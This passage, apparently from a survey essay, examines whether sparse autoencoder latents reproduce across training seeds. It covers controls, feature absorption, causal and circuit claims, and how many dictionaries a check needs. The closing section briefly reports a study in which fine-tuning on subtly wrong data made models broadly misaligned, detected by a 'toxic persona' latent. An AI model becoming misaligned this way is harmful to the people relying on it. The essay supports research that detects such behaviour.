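Ordered SAEs, for example, use a constraint that can suit the data. During training, they have to reconstruct activations from only the first latents in the sequence, with a varying cutoff, so the earliest latents have to capture whatever is most useful. On the artificial data described above, this constraint raised agreement between seeds from 0.57 to 0.66 and agreement with the true directions from 0.48 to 0.81. The second increase was much larger because the constraint removed errors that the ordinary SAEs shared.

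However, Wang and colleagues built those data so that some directions were much more common than others, which gives the method a natural order to find. On other artificial data, ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as the alternatives. On Gemma-2 2B, the early latents of ordered SAEs agreed well across seeds, but their dictionaries as a whole agreed less than those of Matryoshka SAEs, which order groups of latents rather than individual latents.

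A penalty on large weights raises agreement partly by shrinking the dictionary. In Jedryszek and Crook's Pythia 70M experiment, the penalty raised the strictly shared proportion of alive latents from under 2% to about 35%, but it also killed most of the latents. With 40 active latents per token, the fewest they tested, the number of alive latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. Two per cent of 16,384 is about 330, and 35% of 1,699 is about 600, so the number of shared latents may have risen much less than the percentages suggest.

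Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller effective size, but they did not test this by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents.

Duplicate latents can also inflate agreement. Besides searching for the best scores, the method of Choi and colleagues penalises similar latents that fire together. They also tested a version without that penalty, using dictionaries of 12,288 latents:

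| Version | CLIP: cosine between seeds | CLIP: duplicates | Pythia 160M: cosine between seeds | Pythia 160M: duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the similarity penalty | 0.85 | 5,564 | 0.84 | 3,191 |
| Full method | 0.78 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

For both the vision model CLIP and Pythia, the version that agreed more had thousands of redundant latents, so choosing a method by its agreement score alone would have selected the worse dictionary. When a dictionary contains many near-copies of one direction, each copy can pair with a copy in the other dictionary, and every pair raises the average. The advantage in agreement shrank after the team removed the duplicates.

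Strong constraints can also produce agreement while making reconstruction worse. In the DINOv2 comparison by Fel and colleagues, an older technique called convex non-negative matrix factorisation had the highest agreement, 0.933, but explained only 55% of the variance. In the extreme case, a laboratory could give every SAE the same random decoder and never train it, which would produce perfect agreement on directions that contain no information about the model.

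A rise in agreement is more convincing if the dictionaries started from different weights, kept about the same number of distinct alive latents and reconstructed the activations as well as before. The best evidence is better recovery of known directions on artificial data that were not designed to suit the method. Across Choi and colleagues' artificial settings, agreement between the scores of different seeds had a correlation of 0.99 with recovery of the true scores, but they caution that agreement alone does not establish recovery.

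Standard benchmarks are a less reliable substitute. Their scores, like agreement between dictionaries, can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, a widely used collection of benchmarks. One of its metrics tests whether removing the latents tied to one category damages a probe for that category more than probes for others. When the test removed 500 latents, the score varied by only about 3% across repeated runs on the same SAE. Yet the score fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

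### Controls with nothing to find

For SAEs, one counterpart of a knockout cell line is a transformer with random weights. It is a much cruder control because it removes every learned feature instead of only the one under test.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used random transformers as a control in *Automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish trained and random transformers*. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the paper showed that SAEs trained on random transformers can still yield plausible automatic explanations. The explanations therefore fail the control, because they can be plausible even when there are no learned features to explain.

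Gerasimov and colleagues found a much smaller share of stable latents in a random GPT-2 than in the trained one, even though explanations for the random model could still score well. Agreement between seeds therefore distinguished the two models much better than explanation scores did. The result also shows that the shared architecture and SAE settings are not enough to produce the large stable group in the trained GPT-2. A researcher could use the stable share in the random model as a rough estimate of how often the architecture and settings produce spurious agreement.

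The estimate would miss any error that appears only in a trained model. For example, an SAE cannot merge two features that the model has not learned. A more specific control would compare the model with one trained on text that lacks the property in question.

Another control keeps the trained model and randomises the SAE. In one of the baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, each decoder direction had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting direction. Results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B were close to those of ordinary training:

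| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Decoder kept near its random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 85% | 79% |
| Accuracy of explanations | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Classifying text with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Editing facts in the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A comparison between seeds would probably expose these restricted SAEs. Suppose two of them start from different random directions, and a latent in each moves as far as it can towards the same feature. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the two starting directions and the feature are nearly perpendicular. Each latent then consists of 0.8 of its own starting direction and 0.6 of the feature, so their cosine is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far below the usual threshold. If both SAEs had started from the same weights, the cosine would be close to 1 and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

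### Errors that the training objective favours

Comparing SAEs across seeds or with SAEs trained on a random model will not expose an error that lowers the training loss on real activations, because the shared objective favors that error in every SAE. Leaving out rare features is one example. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four architectures on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. The directions they recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. SAEs trained from different seeds would therefore probably miss many of the same rare features, so a feature's absence from all of them would be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

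Feature absorption is harder to notice because the affected latents look normal. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary with one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent should fire on "lion" too, but the specific one can fire in its place. The general latent then has an exception that a reader couldn't infer from its name.

An example shows why training favours absorption. Let g be the direction for "starts with L" and s the direction for "lion", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other, and suppose that the activation for "lion" is g + s. A dictionary with separate latents for g and s needs both to reconstruct this activation, with scores that add up to 2. If the "lion" latent instead points along (g + s)/√2, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a score of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption uses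 fewer latents and has a lower L1 penalty.

Matching by decoder cosine can easily miss the problem. The general latent still points along g, so its cosine with a general latent that has no exception is 1. The altered "lion" latent has a cosine of about 0.71 with an unaltered one, just above the usual threshold. Matching by activations would reveal the exception if only one dictionary had it. If both had it, they would agree completely and both be wrong about "lion".

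The cross-seed comparisons described here did not measure how often seeds absorb the same words. Paulo and Belrose offer indirect evidence that absorption is not the main reason seeds disagree. Absorption increases with longer training, but so does agreement between seeds. We would expect this if seeds tend to share the error, but it doesn't prove that they do. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, but the available test was designed mainly for residual-stream SAEs, and theirs were trained on MLP outputs.

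Changing the sparsity level is more likely than changing the seed to reveal absorption, because sparsity pressure causes absorption. In the earlier example, the latent for inputs that start with "a" stopped having gaps in its coverage when the SAE could use more active latents. A direct check is to run the general latent on a full list of words that start with L and look for the ones it misses. A probe trained on labelled words can then test whether the model's activations still carry the property on the missed words.

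## Which claims survive when several dictionaries must agree

Papers that name a latent usually make several claims. A researcher who reports a "deception latent" claims that the model represents deception and that the name fits the latent, and often that the latent affects what the model does. A second dictionary can support one of these claims without testing the others. The verdicts in this table are inferences, since no study has tested all seven claims on one model.

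| Claim | What several dictionaries would have to show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A feature exists | A latent with the same role in most new dictionaries, and much less often in control models | Weaker form: the pattern is reproducible but may not be a unit of the model |
| A latent's label is right | Matches that fire on the same inputs, including unusual ones, at different sparsity levels | Weaker form: the label needs its own test on labelled inputs |
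| A latent causes a behaviour | The same effect from removing the latent and from removing its match | Stands for some latents, and sometimes only for a group |
| A circuit runs through named latents | The same latents with the same links at every layer | Falls for the latents; the algorithm may survive |
| The model lacks a feature | No trace in any dictionary or probe, at any layer | Falls |
| A list of features is complete | New dictionaries that add nothing | Falls |
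| A subspace or direction carries some information | The information is readable in every run, and better than in control models | Stands |

### Whether a feature exists

If a latent reappears in most new dictionaries, its direction is unlikely to be an accident of the dictionary's starting weights. In the main GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, about half of the latents reappeared almost every time, and far fewer did in a GPT-2 with random weights. This supports the modest claim that the trained model contains a reproducible pattern. However, the model may not use that pattern as a single unit, because every SAE could merge or split the model's features in the same way.

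The neutrino study shows how to test whether latents in different dictionaries have the same role, instead of the same direction. The model, PolarBERT, summarises each detector event in 256 numbers, and each SAE describes that summary with 1,024 latents. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues searched each of four dictionaries from scratch for the latent that best separated bright, clean events from noisy ones, and checked it on new events. They then compared only events with similar brightness, pulse counts and directions, so that a latent could not pass just by tracking one of those properties.

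| | Seed 1 (reference) | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for bright, clean events | 640 | 754 | 617 | 947 |
| AUROC on new events | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.912 | 0.996 |
| Lowest AUROC among matched events | 0.787 | 0.740 | 0.781 | 0.987 |
| Passed every control | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Latent for noisy events | 195 | 539 | None | 706 |
| Lowest AUROC among matched events | 0.854 | 0.715 | – | 0.731 |
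| Passed every control | Yes | No | – | No |

Latent numbers are arbitrary, so the dictionaries agree if some latent in each fills the same role. A latent filled the bright-clean role in all four dictionaries and passed every control in three. That count slightly overstates the agreement, because the researchers identified the role in seed 1, so only the other three dictionaries test it. Two of those passed, and seed 2 failed narrowly. The researchers also tried other widths and sparsity levels, and each dictionary contained a bright-clean latent that passed the controls.

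In seed 1, the noisy-event latent did better among matched events than the bright-clean latent did (0.854 compared with 0.787), but it passed in none of the other dictionaries. A study with only the seed 1 dictionary would have presented the noisy-event latent as the safer finding.

Latents in independently trained SAEs can fire in similar places even when their decoder directions differ. *PhysSAE* trained three SAEs with different seeds on each of 36 networks that solve physics equations. The matched decoder directions had a mean cosine of about 0.27, barely above the 0.255 for random dictionaries of the same size. But each latent had a counterpart in the other dictionaries that fired in much the same places, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.86. The activations occupy only about three to five effective dimensions, so many different sets of 512 directions can produce nearly the same scores.

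Those correlations should be compared with their own chance level, because the study's comparison with random dictionaries covers only the directions. With so few dimensions, the best match among 512 latents could resemble a given latent quite closely by chance.

The study's heat-equation networks show why agreement between seeds is not enough to establish what a network learned in training. Of the six equations compared, the heat equation had the most reproducible latents, and its best latent had a correlation of 0.80 with a physical quantity. But untrained networks and networks trained on other equations produced latents that followed the same quantities just as well. Almost any network can represent a smooth hump of heat, so these latents are weak evidence of what training added.

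### Whether the label is right

Two dictionaries can contain the same latent with the same misleading name, which is especially likely with feature absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured absorption for all 26 letters. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the average rate was 22% to 32% with 20 to 40 active latents. The average was at most 2.4% in every TopK SAE with at least 160 active latents. A dictionary used to check a label should therefore differ from the original in sparsity as well as seed.

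The same study tests names in a way that could also be used to check a label across dictionaries. The researchers show a language model 30 tokens from a set and 30 similar tokens from outside it, and ask for a rule of at most 20 words. In a separate query, the language model gets the rule without these examples and picks out the new tokens that satisfy it. A researcher could write the rule from a latent in one dictionary and score it on the matching latents in the others. A good score in the original dictionary alone is weak evidence, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs with frozen random parts also get good scores.

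Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did check their latents across seeds in a language-model study, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They wanted to list the kinds of steps that models take when they reason at length, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking. They averaged the activations over each sentence of a model's reasoning and trained a very small SAE on the averages. A language model then named each latent from example sentences.

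For one model with 7 billion parameters, the 15-latent SAE was trained with five different seeds. Across all ten pairs, an average of 93.3% of the latents, or 14 of the 15, had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Human annotators' labels also matched 14 of that model's 15 categories.

The 93.3% agreement across seeds is much higher than the agreement between large dictionaries, but the 15 latents may just follow the directions in which sentences differ most. Training SAEs on Gaussian data with the same covariance would show how much of the agreement comes from that alone. The figure also compares only directions, so it doesn't show whether naming the latents separately for each seed would produce the same 15 names.

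### Whether a latent causes a behaviour

To check a causal claim across dictionaries, a researcher has to remove both the original latent and its match in another dictionary. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, the two removals had nearly the same effect for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting, so a claim about one latent has to be tested individually.

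The bright-clean latent passes a looser version of this test. Removing it raised the neutrino model's prediction of its own log error by 0.310, 0.193, 0.295 and 0.612 in the four dictionaries. On the original scale, these increases multiply the predicted error (plus one degree) by 1.2 to 1.8. The claim that the latent lowers the predicted error therefore holds in all four dictionaries, but the size of the effect varies too much to support a claim about it.

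The effect also depends on which part of the model uses the latent. Another component uses the same 256 numbers to estimate the neutrino's direction. Removing the bright-clean latent changed that component's error by 0.034 degrees in the reference dictionary, about the same as removing control latents. The changes were similarly negligible in the other three dictionaries, so the finding that this component does not depend on the latent is reproducible too.

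Even a perfectly reproducible effect doesn't show what a latent does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance from causal role. Its example is zebra finches, which stop singing properly when researchers suddenly silence one brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. Sudden silencing impairs their song partly because it disrupts other parts of the brain.

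Language models can also compensate when researchers remove a component. Using more dictionaries cannot correct for this, because every removal takes place in the same model and can trigger the same compensation. A better test is to state specifically what the latent does, then predict which later activations should change and which should not.

### Whether a circuit runs through named latents

A circuit claim is harder to reproduce because it depends on many latents at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes how researchers build circuits by inserting an SAE at each layer, estimating how much each latent contributes to the model's answer, and keeping only the most important latents. In that study, about 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example had a nonzero estimated contribution before that selection.

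Suppose a circuit has ten latents, each with a 75% chance of having a match in a new dictionary, which was the average in the main GPT-2 experiment. If the chances are independent, all ten will have matches only 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). If each chance is 95%, all ten will have matches 60% of the time. Important latents probably reappear more often than average, which would raise these percentages, but the links between the latents must also be reproducible.

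The SAEs also leave some of each activation unexplained. The circuit study adds this error back and holds it fixed, so that inserting the SAEs does not change the model's output. The error is unlabeled and is not listed among the latents. Two dictionaries leave different errors, so a step that appears as a latent in one dictionary's circuit may be part of the other's error.

A more abstract description of a circuit may hold across dictionaries. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components implementing it changed. Researchers could describe an SAE circuit by its steps, find the latents that perform each step in every dictionary, and check whether disrupting one step has the predicted effect on the next. This is a proposal rather than an established result for SAE circuits.

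### Whether a model lacks a feature

Failing to find a latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) looked for latents that distinguish refusals from wrong answers. It found seven latents connected with polite, apologetic or official language, and none that marked confabulation (made-up answers). The study limits this conclusion to one dictionary at one point in the model. That dictionary explained only half of the variance for each item, so a confabulation signal could easily lie in the other half.

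Training more dictionaries at the same point would not fully solve the problem, because SAEs tend to omit the same rare features. The neutrino study found three other ways to miss something:

- **The wrong layer:** no latent in the last layer's dictionary reliably tracked an event's depth in the detector (the best AUROC was 0.598), but one at layer 2 reached 0.986.
- **Information spread over many latents:** no single latent captured the shape of an event, but linear probes predicted measures of shape with an R² of 0.46 to 0.65.
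- **The wrong training objective:** two dictionaries trained only to preserve the direction estimate had no bright-clean latent, even though the activations contained that information.

A sound absence claim has to specify which layers, dictionaries and probes failed to detect a concept, because their failure does not show that the model doesn't represent it.

### Whether a list of features is complete

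Claims that a dictionary is complete hold up worst, because new dictionaries keep adding latents that earlier ones lack. In the experiment by Paulo and Belrose, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no match after comparison with eight others.

Ecologists estimate how much of a population they have missed by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked animals appear in a second catch. The same calculation for the same Pythia 160M dictionaries, which had 32,768 latents each and shared 42% of them, gives an estimated total of 32,768 / 0.42, or about 78,000 patterns.

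This estimate is unreliable. The method assumes that every pattern is equally easy to find, and it usually gives too low a total when that is false. Spurious latents raise the total. If some latents are arbitrary axes of a shared subspace, there is no fixed set of patterns to count.

A small dictionary can look complete because researchers choose how many latents it has. Venhoff and colleagues tried SAEs with 5 to 50 latents and found that their quality score rose with size, with most of the gain coming by 10 to 20 latents. The high agreement between their SAEs shows that a 15-part description of reasoning is repeatable for that model, but can't establish that the model has 15 kinds of reasoning step.

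Claims about a dictionary as a whole can hold across seeds even when many of the individual latents differ. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* measured the share of latents that persist in every larger dictionary, then repeated the measurement with a new seed. At a width of 32,768, only 54.5% of latents matched between the two seeds, but the share that persisted was almost the same (48.5% and 48.8%). It was also similar at 4,096 (72.6% and 72.7%) and at 512 (59.2% and 57.2%).

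### Whether a subspace or direction carries information

A claim that information is readable from a layer does not depend on how an SAE divides the layer's activations into latents. Researchers can test the claim with a probe.

*PhysSAE* predicted that a network trained on an equation would represent the equation's individual terms. Before training networks on three new equations, it wrote five predictions and their scoring rules into the analysis code and stored a timestamped record. To pass, a probe's R² had to exceed the 95th percentile of 23 control networks by at least 0.05. One prediction was a negative control, which said that the size of the solution should not pass because any network can represent it.

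All five predictions held, with 23 of 24 individual items passing. In one equation, probes recovered the diffusion term with an R² of 0.991, compared with 0.149 for the controls. This result does not depend on any two dictionaries sharing a direction. SAE latents also followed all six terms better than the controls did, but by smaller margins.

A model can contain information without using it, as the neutrino model's direction component shows. A very large subspace, such as the one that holds GPT-2's unstable latents, can also pass the check too easily.

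### Choosing the level at which to test

Hu and colleagues argue that when a finding changes between runs, researchers should look for the level of description at which it stays the same. Their example is the reproducible subspaces behind unstable latents. On this view, disagreement between dictionaries can show that a single latent was the wrong thing to study.

Removing noisy-event latents had a consistent effect only when the whole family was removed, which fits their argument. But results for a whole family are not always more stable than results for a single latent. Removing the single bright-clean latent left the direction estimate essentially unchanged in all four dictionaries, while removing the whole family of clean-event latents did so in only three. In the fourth, the rule that defined the family had also picked up a latent that was necessary for the reconstruction, and the output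 changed by about 10 degrees.

A researcher could also broaden a claim until the dictionaries agree, moving from a latent to a family of latents to a subspace and reporting whichever one passed. Trying several levels is reasonable during exploration, but the chosen level then needs a test on dictionaries that were not used to choose it.

### A procedure

The following steps combine practices from these studies with inferences from the evidence on shared errors.

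1. **Fix the claim and what would refute it.** Write down the level, the similarity threshold and the number of dictionaries that must pass before training the new ones. Count only new dictionaries as tests.
2. **Choose what to vary.** Always use new starting weights, and preferably a new data order. Vary sparsity to test a label, width to test for splitting, and text to test whether the latent depends on one collection. If the original SAE used a method designed to raise agreement, train at least one without it. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, ties each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction, which narrows the range of dictionaries that training can reach.
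3. **Train for long enough.** Continue until the decoder directions stop changing, and set the rules for rejecting a failed SAE in advance.
4. **Match on what the claim is about.** Use decoder directions for a claim about steering and activations for a claim about when a latent fires. For a claim about a concept, repeat the whole search in every dictionary.
5. **Compare with chance.** Run the same steps on an untrained model, on Gaussian activations, or on a model trained for something else.
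6. **Test the effects.** On new inputs, remove the latent and its match, and compare both with control latents that fire about as often.
7. **Report every result.** State how many latents and dictionaries were tested, including those that failed.

A planned test passed in only three of four neutrino dictionaries because, in the fourth, two latents shared a role that a single latent filled in the others. Changing both latents together restored the expected result, but Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues label that analysis as post hoc and still report three out of four. *PhysSAE* likewise reports that, for one equation, the result was the opposite of an earlier prediction about the effect of removing latents.

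### How many dictionaries are enough

The number of dictionaries to compare depends on how reliable the latent has to be. If a latent reappears in a new dictionary with probability p, and the runs are independent, it has a match in all N new dictionaries with probability pᴺ.

| Reappearance probability | Match in one new dictionary | Matches in all of four | Matches in at least three of four |
|---|---|---|---|
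| 0.05 | 5% | Below 0.001% | 0.05% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 6% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 32% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 81% | 99% |

Four new dictionaries are enough to remove nearly all of the latents that almost never reappear, but they are less good at separating the moderately reliable from the very reliable. Requiring a match in all four rejects about a fifth of the latents that reappear 95% of the time, while requiring only three accepts almost a third of those that reappear half the time.

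Screening more latents produces more false passes, so the number tested belongs in the report. Among 1,000 latents that each have a 0.5 probability of reappearing in a given dictionary, about 60 would match in all four by chance.

A latent that has had no match in any run may still reappear occasionally. If p is the probability that it reappears in a given run, the 95% upper bound on p after N runs without a match is the solution to (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05. For small p this gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95 runs the bound is about 0.03. With four runs the approximation is too loose, and the exact bound is 0.53, so four runs without a match are still compatible with a latent that reappears half of the time.

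By the same calculation, four matches out of four put a 95% lower bound of only 0.47 on p. Showing that a latent reappears at least 95% of the time would take 59 matches in 59 runs. The bright-clean latent's two passes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as about 14%, so the evidence from other widths and sparsity levels matters a lot.

All of these figures concern reappearance, not truth, so an error that every SAE makes passes any number of runs.

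Training this many SAEs takes a lot of compute, but the same set can be used to check every claim about a layer. A laboratory could train four, use them to screen all its candidates, and train more only when an important decision depends on a particular latent. Predictors that need only one run can help choose the candidates.

### Rare features and pooled dictionaries

A strict agreement rule will discard some real features, especially rare ones, and a feature that matters for safety may well be rare. Researchers should therefore treat a claim as unconfirmed, rather than false, when its feature has no match. They can then train autoencoders on text with more examples of the property, or collect labelled examples and fit a probe.

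Researchers can also combine dictionaries instead of keeping only the latents they share. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) proposes two methods. Bagging combines the latents of SAEs trained from different starting weights, while boosting trains each new SAE on the error left by the earlier ones. The combined dictionary keeps rare features that appear in only one SAE, but it also keeps spurious latents and grows with every SAE added.

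Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from several SAEs and built new SAEs from the most reproducible ones. To avoid duplicates, they dropped any latent whose cosine similarity with one already in the pool was at least 0.7. Stable latents made up most of the new dictionary even with a modest number of source SAEs. The dictionary also remained competitive with an ordinary SAE on standard benchmarks.

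Leaving out the latents that seldom reappear across dictionaries gives researchers a more dependable dictionary for everyday use, but it makes the problem with rare features worse. A sensible compromise would be to keep every latent and list the probability that it reappears. Researchers could then search all of the latents and see which ones need further evidence.

Pooling doesn't remove errors that the source SAEs share. Independently confirming a pooled latent requires new runs, because the researchers selected it for its agreement with the source SAEs.

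### When a useful tool need not be unique

Many people who use SAEs want a tool rather than a description of the model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives the example of a model that mixes Chinese text into its answer to an English prompt. Ranking the latents by how strongly they fire identifies one for Chinese, which developers can use to control the unwanted text. If this works on new prompts, it doesn't matter whether another dictionary has the same latent.

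A latent can also be reproducible without being very useful. The bright-clean latent recurs across dictionaries, but it is poor at choosing the events with the smallest errors because it fires on only about 14% of them. Simple predictors that use all 256 numbers do much better.

Venhoff and colleagues also tested their reasoning categories by using them to steer base models, which have not had the extra training in reasoning. Steering closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was trained on another model's worked answers. They trained three sets of steering directions for each model and used whichever did best on separate data. Picking the best set is a good way to build a tool, but an average over all three would be better evidence of how reproducible the result is.

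The pragmatic defence fails when someone uses a tool's success to support a claim about what the model contains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) shows where this could arise, in models that begin to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as subtly wrong health advice. A "toxic persona" latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. It became more active when only 5% of the training data was wrong, before the usual evaluations detected any misbehaviour.

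A team that uses this latent as an alarm can test it on newly fine-tuned models, and a missing match in another dictionary would not count against that use. But if the team concludes that a model is safe because the latent does not activate, it is claiming that something is absent, and one dictionary cannot support that claim.
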